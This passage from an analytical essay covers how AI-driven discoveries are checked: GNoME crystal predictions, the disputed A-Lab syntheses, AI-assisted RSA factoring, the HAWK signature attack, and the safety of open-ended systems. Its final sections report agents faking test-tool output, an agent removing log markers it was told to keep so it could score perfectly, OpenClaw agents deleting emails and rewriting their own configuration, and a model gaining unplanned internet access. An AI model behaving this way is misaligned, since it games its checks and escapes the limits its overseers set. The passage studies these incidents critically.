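If only the winners are rechecked, a false kernel found early in the search may serve as the model for hundreds of later ones, and rejecting it at the end may leave nothing worth keeping. A proof of correctness also doesn't show that a speed-up is meaningful. The 100 verified tasks include the diagonal multiplication, and a proved kernel for it could still look dozens of times faster than PyTorch just because the baseline multiplies by so many zeros.

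## Predicted materials: when the evaluator is a model of nature

Nobody can compute the right answer for a crystal that doesn't exist yet, whereas even a badly built GPU benchmark could use PyTorch to compute the right output. A program can estimate the crystal's energy from a physical model, or a laboratory can try to make it. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME used such estimates to propose millions of crystals, and researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making dozens of predicted compounds. The disputes that followed involve three separate problems: the physical model can be wrong, someone can misread a measurement, and a correct score can belong to a material nobody wants.

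### What GNoME scored

A crystal is stable in GNoME's sense if no combination of other compounds made from the same atoms has a lower energy. Suppose the elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with an energy of −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom, counting the pure elements as zero. The four atoms in a proposed compound, A₃B, could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, with a total energy of −2.0 eV, or −0.50 eV per atom. If A₃B has a computed energy of −0.52 eV per atom, it is 20 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom lower than this mixture and counts as stable. At −0.48 eV per atom, it should break down into AB and A. The lowest energies across all compositions form the convex hull, and GNoME scored each crystal by its energy relative to the hull.

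Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, generated more than a billion candidates, largely by swapping elements in known crystals. They estimated the candidates' energies with a neural network, then checked the promising ones with density functional theory (DFT), a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics. They trained the next version of the network on the DFT results. Over six rounds, the share of the network's selections that DFT confirmed as stable rose from less than 6 percent to more than 80 percent. The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to earlier databases. Many of these compete with one another, and 381,000 were on the hull once it included all the new structures.

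DFT corrected the network's errors, but nothing in the loop compared DFT with real crystals. Merchant and colleagues did that separately and found that other researchers had independently made 736 of the stable structures. This is good evidence that a low computed energy is informative, but it doesn't give a success rate, because those researchers were not working through GNoME's list.

### Errors in the model

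DFT relies on an approximation called a functional, and different functionals can give different verdicts on whether a crystal is stable. Merchant and colleagues recalculated some crystals with a functional that is more accurate on average, and 84 percent of those with two or three elements remained stable. *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (Aduru, 2026) breaks down 139,541 such recalculations by chemistry. The verdict changed in 13 percent of cases overall, but in 4 percent for one group of four-element alloys, 31 percent for one group of four-element oxides, and 43 percent for crystals containing iron.

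Aduru, who runs a materials-informatics company, stresses that these figures measure disagreement between two methods, not error. The second functional is no better than the first for some kinds of material. The overall figure also depends on which competing compounds the hull includes, and rises to 26 percent with a larger reference set. Searching for low energies may make the predictions less reliable by favouring crystals whose energy the first functional underestimates, much as a kernel search favours programs that the test wrongly accepts. Aduru looked for this bias, but the available comparison was too weak to rule it out.

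The calculations also describe crystals at absolute zero, whereas chemists usually make them in furnaces. *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) gives the example of TbSmSeO₂, in which GNoME put terbium and samarium ions on separate sites in a regular arrangement. The two ions have the same charge and nearly the same size, so at high temperatures they would almost certainly mix at random. Random mixing raises the entropy, which favours the disordered crystal more strongly as the temperature rises. At 1,000 °C, complete mixing in this compound would lower the free energy by about 30 meV per atom, more than the 20 meV margin that made A₃B stable.

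Without the ordering, TbSmSeO₂ has the same structure as a lanthanum compound that chemists have known since 1960. Cheetham and Seshadri then drew ten entries at random from the 384,870 in GNoME's public list of stable structures, and traced every one to a known structure. Ten is a small sample, because even if a quarter of the entries had new structures, about one sample in 18 would contain none. Still, artificial ordering probably inflates the count of more than 45,500 new structure types that Merchant and colleagues had made with software.

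### A good score for a useless crystal

The two functionals agreed best on crystals containing actinium, where the second reversed only 1.4 percent of the first's verdicts, the lowest figure for any of the 83 elements Aduru lists. Yet hardly anyone could use these crystals, because actinium is intensely radioactive and a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it. Cheetham and Seshadri count about 6,750 actinium compounds in the list. Together with compounds of five other radioactive elements, they make up about 11 percent of the entries. A better energy calculation would not remove these compounds, because their calculated energies may well be right. Someone has to add a requirement that the elements be available, as the A-Lab's designers did when they excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements from its targets.

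Cheetham and Seshadri conclude that there is "scant evidence" of compounds that are all three of new, credible and useful. They would call GNoME's output a list of proposed compounds rather than materials, because nobody has shown what the compounds can do. Merchant and colleagues had already listed disorder, and whether the crystals can be made, as open problems. But in their abstract they also described the results as "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity", which is hard to reconcile with those caveats. Cheetham and Seshadri do accept that the proposed compositions are credible overall, and they expect some of the entries to be new.

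### How the A-Lab read its X-rays

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab. The lab chose targets that the Materials Project, a public database, listed as theoretical and as stable or very nearly so. Models trained on published recipes chose the starting powders and the temperature. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then took an X-ray pattern of the product. The team reported that the lab made 41 of 58 targets in 17 days. The paper's original title had "novel materials" in place of "inorganic materials".

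X-rays scatter from a crystal most strongly at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, so each crystal produces a pattern of peaks. In Rietveld refinement, an analyst adjusts a model of the sample until its calculated peaks match the measured ones. The A-Lab automated this step. According to their supplementary notes, Szymanski and colleagues trained the program on eight patterns from samples of a single compound and rewarded it for reducing the mismatch between calculated and measured peaks. The laboratory stopped work on a target once the target appeared to make up more than half of the product. A small mismatch shows that the proposed crystal could have produced the peaks, but a known crystal might fit them equally well.

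In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-analysed all the products the A-Lab team had reported, including two made with human help. Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London led the work. They found at least one problem in 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, and more than one in several.

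| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fits the measured pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The fit uses a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted ordering, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the compound was already known | 3 |

The compound Mg₃NiO₄ shows how the re-analysis worked. The predicted structure had magnesium and nickel in a regular arrangement, which would produce an extra peak near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had no such peak. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the spacing of the atoms shrinks almost evenly as the share of nickel rises, from 4.214 ångströms for the pure magnesium compound to 4.172 for the pure nickel one. The sample's spacing of 4.203 suggests that about 26 percent of its metal atoms were nickel, close to the 25 percent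 in Mg₃NiO₄. The laboratory had therefore most likely made an ordinary mixed oxide that chemists had studied for years.

In other cases, even a careful reading of the X-ray data could not have settled the matter. One target contained tin and antimony, neighbours in the periodic table that scatter X-rays almost identically, so the ordered and disordered versions of the compound have nearly the same pattern. Leeman and colleagues could explain the data with a known disordered compound and some tin oxide. Confirming an ordered version would require a different kind of measurement.

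Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the lab's leaders, had answered Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement" and said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. He also offered new evidence that the products contained the right ingredients, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. That evidence does not settle the dispute, because an ordered crystal, a disordered one and a mixture of several compounds can all contain the same elements in the same proportions.

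In *Author Correction*, published in Nature in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that "new" had meant new to the laboratory's prediction system, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, and reclassified four others as inconclusive after refitting the patterns by hand. The total is now 36 of 57 targets, and "inorganic" has replaced "novel" in the paper's title. These 36 are not the same set as the 36 in the re-analysis.

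In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues concede the critics' main point about novelty. Part of the remaining disagreement is about the specification. Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues count it as a known compound. Dairaghi (2026) reports in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* that the A-Lab's group has since begun sending ambiguous X-ray results to a human expert.

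The A-Lab's failures also exposed errors in the physical model. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead. DFT had put LaMnO₃ 120 meV per atom above the hull, which should make it very unstable, but chemists have often made it. With a realistic energy for LaMnO₃, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would no longer count as stable. Szymanski and colleagues attribute three of the 17 failures to computational errors of this kind and 11 to slow reactions. They saw no clear relation between a target's computed stability and whether the laboratory made it. This is weak evidence against the stability score, because every target had already passed a stability filter.

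### Cheap proxies and occasional real tests

Novikov and colleagues placed tasks that require manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope, partly because of the time each test takes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Janus* that checking AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme takes about 0.7 milliseconds, while putting one battery cell through 100 charging cycles takes about four days. A computer could check roughly 500 million such schemes in that time.

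Researchers can instead train a substitute that is easier to run, called a proxy evaluator, on a few real results. Liu and colleagues show the danger of this approach with a fluorescent protein whose variants other scientists had already measured. They trained a proxy on variants close to the natural protein, then searched for variants that maximised the proxy's score. As the search moved away from the training data, that score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

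The Janus system updates its proxies during the search. A language model uses knowledge of the problem to write the proxies as programs, and Janus fits their parameters to real results. It keeps the proxies that are best at picking out the top candidates, and relies more on those whose recent recommendations turned out well. Janus uses the proxies only to choose which candidates to test. A candidate must undergo a real evaluation before it can become a parent of later ones or the final answer. Janus also sends some unranked candidates straight to the real evaluator, in case all the proxies overlook the same good candidates.

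Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a similar search without proxies. The table shows how many real evaluations each needed to reach 99 percent of the improvement that the search without proxies eventually achieved.

| Task | Without proxies | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Fast charging of a battery | 82 | 32 |
| Managing queues in a network | 222 | 100 |
| Separating wavelengths of light on a chip | 48 | 40 |
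| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
| Stocking and delivering perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average saving was 59 percent, although each method had only three runs per task. The "real" evaluators in these experiments were simulators, so the results show that Janus saves simulator runs but don't yet show that it works with physical experiments. If a program in a laboratory misread the X-rays, as in the A-Lab, Janus would treat the misreadings as real results and adjust its proxies to predict them.

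GNoME had a similar structure, with the neural network as a proxy for DFT, but DFT is also a proxy for the laboratory. Better use of the more demanding tests can help at each stage. Aduru asked which crystals to recalculate if there is only enough computing time for a fifth of them. Choosing those closest to the hull finds 40 percent of the disagreements between the two functionals, and also considering their chemistry raises this to 46 percent.

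### What chemists have made since

Newer projects that combine AI screening with careful laboratory work have reported far fewer materials. Dairaghi describes a 2024 project led by Joseph Montoya of the Toyota Research Institute that screened three-element oxides for about $2.50 of electricity per compound identified. The team removed compounds with rare or toxic elements, chose six finalists and reported one new crystal, made of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. In 2025, a collaboration led by Nanyang Technological University in Singapore reported two new crystals of the same class.

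*From prediction to realization*, a 2026 review, contrasts the millions of structures that AI has identified as stable with the several hundred that researchers had made by publication. Nobody has tried to make most of the predicted structures, so the gap does not mean that most of the predictions are wrong. At the A-Lab's corrected rate of 36 compounds in 17 days, one such laboratory would need about 490 years to make GNoME's 381,000 crystals, even if all of them could be made.

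## Factored keys and a broken signature scheme: correct results that can do harm

One multiplication shows whether the factors of a large number are right, whereas chemists argued for more than two years about whether the A-Lab had made anything new. In September 2026, two engineers used AI coding agents to factor larger numbers of the kind used in RSA encryption than anyone had publicly factored before. In July, Anthropic had published an attack, found by its model Claude, on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. An attack on encryption can do harm only if it is correct, and then it helps people steal data as well as protect it.

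### Why RSA depends on factoring

An RSA user picks two large primes, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Suppose the primes are 3 and 11, so the public number is 33. The user also publishes an exponent, here 3. To send the message 4, a stranger computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The user raises 31 to a secret exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which is the original message.

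To find the secret exponent, the user subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results, which gives 2 × 10 = 20. Three times the exponent must leave remainder 1 when divided by 20, so 7 works, since 3 × 7 = 21. Anyone who can factor 33 can do the same calculation and read every message sent with this key. A modern key uses a 617-digit product, which no publicly known method can factor on an ordinary computer in a useful amount of time.

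Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People believe that no fast method exists because decades of attempts to find one have failed, and the claim that a program has no security holes can rest on the same kind of evidence. Proofs about encryption software usually assume that problems like factoring are hard, so a fast factoring method could let attackers read the messages even though every proof was still valid.

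### Two records in sixteen days

In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of challenge numbers, each the product of two secret primes. Until September 2026, the largest anyone had publicly factored was RSA-250, which has 250 digits, or 829 bits. According to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), factoring it would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. Tens of thousands of machines shared the work over a few months.

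On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number that divides the 862-bit RSA-260. Lu said only, perhaps as a joke, that the method was "good old paper and pencil". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI and suggested that he had tried random primes until one worked, which can't be right because there are more than 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Lu used Devin, Cognition's coding agent. Even while the method was unclear, anyone could confirm the answer by dividing RSA-260 by Lu's number.

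On 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit (896-bit) number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number, its two factors and almost nothing else. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391. Multiplying the full factors to check every digit takes a computer well under a second.

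Neither engineer needed a new algorithm. Ivezic reports that the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors (GPUs) and used idle machines. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, puts the factoring of RSA-896 at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 processors running continuously.

### From a challenge number to a real key

RSA-896 protects nothing, so its factors alone harm nobody. The danger is that someone could run the same software on a number that is in use as a key. The multiplication that confirms the factors gives no information about how much that would cost. The best publicly known method for large numbers, the number field sieve, takes time roughly proportional to

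exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where N is the number to factor. This formula is only approximate, but it fits what experts have estimated. *Factorization of a 768-Bit RSA Modulus*, the account of a record from 2009, put the work for 1,024 bits at about a thousand times that for 768 bits, and the formula gives 1,200. Scaling up from Weis's 30 GPU-years gives these figures:

| Length of number | Work compared with RSA-896 | Approximate cost |
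|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 GPU-years |
| 1,024 bits | 30 | 900 GPU-years |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion | 1 trillion GPU-years |

An organisation with 10,000 GPUs could therefore factor a 1,024-bit key in about a month, if the software worked as efficiently at that size. This supports Weis's judgement, reported by Ivezic, that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre GPU fleets. Factoring a 2,048-bit key would take a million GPUs a million years.

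Scientific American was less worried after the first record and called such projects "more of a curiosity than a realistic threat", because RSA in practice uses keys of about 2,000 bits or more. That doesn't contradict Weis, who was talking about shorter keys. They disagree about how much those keys still matter, which mathematics can't settle because it depends on how many old devices and servers still use them. Price also limits the danger. If a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent, 900 GPU-years cost about $16 million, and the attacker has to pay again for each new key. Few keys are worth that much, although an attacker with idle machines would pay far less.

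### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature lets anyone confirm who sent a message or a software update. The sender signs with a private key, and others check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who can work out the private key from the public one can forge signatures. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, so HAWK's designers, who include Léo Ducas of Leiden University, wanted a signature scheme that would resist quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as experimental. The scheme was a candidate for a NIST standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

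Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a much faster way to recover HAWK's private keys. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of steps fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its old level of security, which would remove much of its advantage over rival schemes.

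The work took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in usage costs. One researcher supervised it, mostly by giving advice on managing the project. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. One of the model's agents had rejected the central idea as infeasible before another made it work. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

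Anthropic could test the attack by running it on HAWK-256, which HAWK's designers had provided as a deliberately weak challenge. A tester generates a random pair of keys, gives the program only the public key and checks whether it returns a private key that produces valid signatures. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time as three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 cores. The best earlier attack would have needed about 28,000 years on the same server if each of its steps took as long as a step of the new attack.

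Nobody has broken the larger versions meant for real use, and Anthropic says that doing so remains impractical. The claim is that these versions are much weaker than their designers believed. The evidence is a mathematical analysis of how the computation needed for the attack grows with key size. Breaking HAWK-256 is not enough to prove the claim, because an attack might exploit something peculiar to small keys. HAWK's designers, who had more reason than anyone to find a mistake in the attack, had known about it since June. They confirmed that it seriously weakened the scheme and withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published.

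Another result from the same model, a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, was much harder to check. AES is the most widely used cipher of its type, and the weakened form has seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. The attack requires about 2⁸⁹ operations, so nobody can run it. The model took a week to find the method, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Cryptography Engineering still doubts that the analysis on paper guarantees a real gain in speed. Attacks that someone can carry out are the easiest to verify, but they are also the most dangerous.

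### When a correct result protects and when it harms

Nobody relied on HAWK when Anthropic found the attack, so the designers could remove the danger by withdrawing the scheme. If NIST had made it a standard and banks had used it for five years, the analysis would have been just as correct, and the program would have passed the same test. But anyone with a practical version of the attack could have forged a bank's signatures until it replaced its software. Whether the result is safe to use or share therefore depends on who has it, when they get it and which systems are in use.

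Timing matters even more for encryption than for signatures. A bank can block new forgeries by no longer accepting an old signature key, but changing an encryption key doesn't protect messages that someone has already copied. If a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years and the hospital needs five years to change its encryption, records it sends just before the change must resist every attack invented in the next 25 years. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

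### Does publishing make everyone safer?

Entrust's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) calls the discovery evidence that NIST's process is working as intended. Entrust sells security products, but it is right about HAWK. Public review exists to find such flaws before anyone depends on a scheme. It also worked in 2022, when researchers broke another candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop. Publishing a flaw does little harm when a scheme has no users, and it warns the designers of similar schemes.

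There are also good reasons to publish the factors of RSA challenge numbers. Nadia Heninger, who helped set the 2020 record, says in UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* that regular records are needed to update advice on key sizes. Owners of 1,024-bit keys have long been able to switch to longer ones, and a record gives them a reason to hurry. The factors also prove that a method works without revealing it, as Lu's post did. Publishing the adapted software is riskier, because it would immediately save attackers the engineering work, while replacing the keys in old equipment could take years.

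A harder case arose in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and were withholding their methods. Three US government bodies, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, responded that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for faster upgrades. The affected systems are in use and slow to repair. Matishak and Martin report that a US executive order gives government agencies until 2035 to finish moving to quantum-resistant encryption, which does not share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027. Publishing a working attack before most users had moved would help attackers more than defenders.

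Withholding the methods has drawbacks too. Checking is what makes such results trustworthy, but outsiders can't check these and have to take the word of two companies and a government. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, who had been briefed, telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common basis for encryption, is affected. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thinks that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than believed, while RSA might serve as a temporary solution. His guess, published within about a day of the NSA's advice, may be wrong, but it shows that even a warning without details can point attackers towards a target.

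Secrecy also lasts only until someone else finds the same weakness. The HAWK attack cost about $100,000 and needed no specialist in the field, which suggests that other groups with similar models could repeat work of this kind. Anthropic and OpenAI defend their research by arguing that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good reason to look for weaknesses and warn defenders early, but not to publish working attacks at once. A few months of secrecy can still protect many people if they use the time to upgrade.

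Anthropic handled another recent result differently. In November it found a new attack on the mathematics behind some of the quantum-resistant standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic shared the attack with outside cryptographers two weeks before the group published its assessment. Breaking even the smallest versions of the standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer, so attackers could not use the published details.

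| Result | Was the system in use? | Could anyone carry out the attack? | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | No | Only on the small challenge version | Designers told in June, details published on 28 July |
| Quantum-resistant standards | Yes | No | Outside experts told on 16 November, details published by 30 November |
| Weaknesses announced in December | Yes | Not known publicly | Government told, methods withheld |

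The review group also wants AI companies to report which systems their models failed to break, what the models tried and how much effort went into the attempts. Such reports would help people choose which systems to move to, and would help attackers much less than a working method would. The reports could not prove that a system is secure. Experts had tried to break HAWK for two years without success before a model broke it in 60 hours.

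## Open-ended AI systems: what checking outputs leaves unassessed

No risk assessment from before July 2026 could have listed Claude's attack on HAWK, because nobody knew such an attack existed. People value open-ended AI systems partly for results that no one can predict. Some researchers conclude that these systems can't be judged safe in advance. Others reply that they don't have to be, as long as someone checks each result before it is used.

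### What "open-ended" means

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the term by means of an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts. The observer studies the first t of them and builds a statistical model to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the expected error in predicting artifact number T after seeing t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

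- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later artifact T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: for every T, seeing more of the earlier artifacts lowers the error, so ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

Here is a made-up example in which errors rise along each row, as novelty requires, and fall down each column, as learnability requires.

| Artifacts seen | Error on the 40th | Error on the 50th | Error on the 60th |
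|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 30 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition, because an observer who has learned the statistics of the noise has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, it fails the learnability condition, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on who is observing it and for how long. A stream of new aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn from it. AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world, kept producing novelty for about a month of training before it levelled off.

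Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, since it has to find solutions that no human has recorded. A model trained on a fixed dataset eventually stops surprising an observer who can model the same data. They therefore want to combine language models with methods that propose ideas, test them and build on the results. They cite FunSearch as an early example, limited to one kind of domain.

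They also admit that such systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design" and often have no well-defined objective that a designer could adjust. Their partial answer is learnability. If the artifacts become too complex for people to follow, the system is no longer open-ended for human observers and has lost both its usefulness and its safety. Requiring that people can follow the artifacts is stricter than requiring correctness. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, is correct but mostly incomprehensible.

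### The warning

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt this definition and draw a more pessimistic conclusion. They treat safety as changing over time. Let R_t(A) be the harm an observer expects from a future artifact A, given what the observer has learned by time t. The artifact counts as acceptably safe if R_t(A) is at most a threshold ε. Suppose ε is 1, and after ten artifacts the observer estimates 0.2 for the 20th and 3 for the 200th. The 200th exceeds the threshold, so approving the system because the 20th looks harmless would be a mistake. The novelty condition implies that some later artifacts will always be harder to predict, so a test before deployment can't establish whether the system will remain safe.

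Sheth and colleagues take their real examples from OpenClaw, an AI agent that people gave access to their own accounts and files. One OpenClaw agent had instructions to ask before acting, lost them when its working memory filled up, and began deleting its user's emails. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the agent's configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Neither system was fully open-ended, but the researchers present them as early signs of what more autonomous systems could do.

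An unpredictable output is not necessarily unsafe, because an observer who cannot predict an artifact can still work out the most harm it could do. Nobody could have predicted which 512 points FunSearch would choose, but the output was certain to be a list of points. Sheth and colleagues mention FunSearch among their risks, but as an example of wasted resources, because it searched for so long before it found a useful bin-packing heuristic.

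They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. They illustrate this claim but do not derive it. AlphaEvolve's work on MAX-4-CUT seems to be a counterexample, because a faster verifier widened the search and a final recheck kept the result sound. The triangle is better understood as a common pressure on developers than as a law.

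### The argument for checking afterwards

The estimate R_t(A) uses only what the observer knew before the artifact existed, but someone who waits for the artifact can examine it directly. The pair check on a cap set works the same way for the first artifact as for the millionth, however strange the program that produced it. Because each artifact gets its own check, approval of one never has to carry over to the next.

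Suppose an artifact can affect the world only after it passes the evaluator, and the evaluator passes only artifacts that meet a specification ruling out unacceptable harm. Then every released artifact is acceptable, however unpredictable the system is. This follows from these two premises without any assumptions about the generator, which could be error-prone or even adversarial.

It is still disputed whether real systems satisfy the two suppositions. The evaluators described so far mostly test something narrower than harm. Li writes that, for agents that produce algorithms and proofs, a pass supports the claim that the candidate meets the stated constraints but does not automatically support any broad empirical claim.

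### Whether FunSearch is a fair example

Pursuing a fixed score set by people does not disqualify FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as open-ended systems under the definition in Hughes and colleagues. Their leading example is AlphaGo, which had the fixed aim of winning at Go and kept finding strategies that surprised experts and taught them something.

Sheth and colleagues use the same definition, but add that open-ended systems do not optimise a fixed objective. AlphaGo fits the definition but does not meet this added condition. Much of the warning depends on the condition. As Sheth and colleagues note, when the reward is fixed, an observer can at least predict that the system will tend towards outcomes with high reward. FunSearch's users, for example, could foresee that it would produce a program for building large cap sets, but not what the program would be.

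The objection is therefore partly right. FunSearch gives little evidence about a system that chooses its own goals, but it does show that novelty alone does not make a system hard to assess.

In practice, a system can also be open-ended in one sense but not the other. AgentDiscover's coding agent plans its own search, but Farahbakhsh and colleagues fix the score used to evaluate its results. They contrast their system with AI research agents whose open-ended work has to be judged by people or tested in experiments.

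Some checks would still work on a system that picked its own problems. If it invented conjectures and proved them in Lean, the kernel would check each proof regardless of who had chosen the statement. The kernel couldn't assess whether the statement was worth proving, though, and Hughes and colleagues expect that an undirected system might end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. That would waste computing power but not be very dangerous.

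### An agent that rewrites itself

Unlike a cap set, an agent produced by an AI system can act after it is made. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Almost no useful change to an AI system can be proved beneficial in this way. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

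Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and two simple tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores raise an agent's chances, and having many offspring lowers them, but no agent's chance falls to zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes one improvement to itself.
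3. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts benchmark tasks, starting with ten and going on to more if it does well.
5. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Only the code around the language model changes. After 80 cycles, which took about two weeks on one of the benchmarks, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks used from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. The first agent had solved 20 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. One would expect a smaller gain on the full benchmark after selecting agents on so few tasks.

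Other tests suggest that much of the improvement was real. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, although the search had never used Polyglot. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 percent compared with the starting agent's 20 percent. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19 percent for the starting agent. The changes were ordinary engineering, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best.

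The benchmark scored only the finished code, so its scores could not be used to detect misbehavior by some agents while they were writing it. Zhang and colleagues found that agents wrote text imitating the output of a testing tool, which reported that their code had passed tests they had never run. The agents then carried on as if the tests had passed. This could not directly raise a benchmark score, because a separate program runs the benchmark's tests.

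The researchers then had the system try to fix this fault, using markers in the logs to distinguish real from invented tool use. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it was instructed to leave them alone. This is another case of evaluator exploitation, but here the program that cheated was an agent that would go on to write its own successors.

People caught the trick because they could read the code changes. The archive makes this kind of review possible by recording every agent's ancestry. Zhang and colleagues also ran all the agents in sandboxes with time limits and restricted network access, and did not let them change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. They reported no harmful or malicious behaviour. Almost all of these safeguards act on the process rather than the output, so a benchmark score would be the same without them.

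Later systems have loosened one of the restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer designs such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task, so no evaluator tests the new version before it is used. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping one part of such a system unmodifiable and able to evaluate and stop the rest.

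How an AI system carries out a task can matter even when nobody intends to use the result, as two incidents in 2026 show. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In both cases the model acted before it gave a final answer, so checking that answer would have been too late.

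This is the most damaging objection to the argument for checking afterwards, but it applies to some systems more than others. The argument assumes that nothing leaves the system before the check. That is close to true for systems like FunSearch, whose programs ran in a sandbox and were written by a model with no tools. It is false as soon as an agent that needs the internet or a laboratory starts work.

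### Guaranteed safe AI

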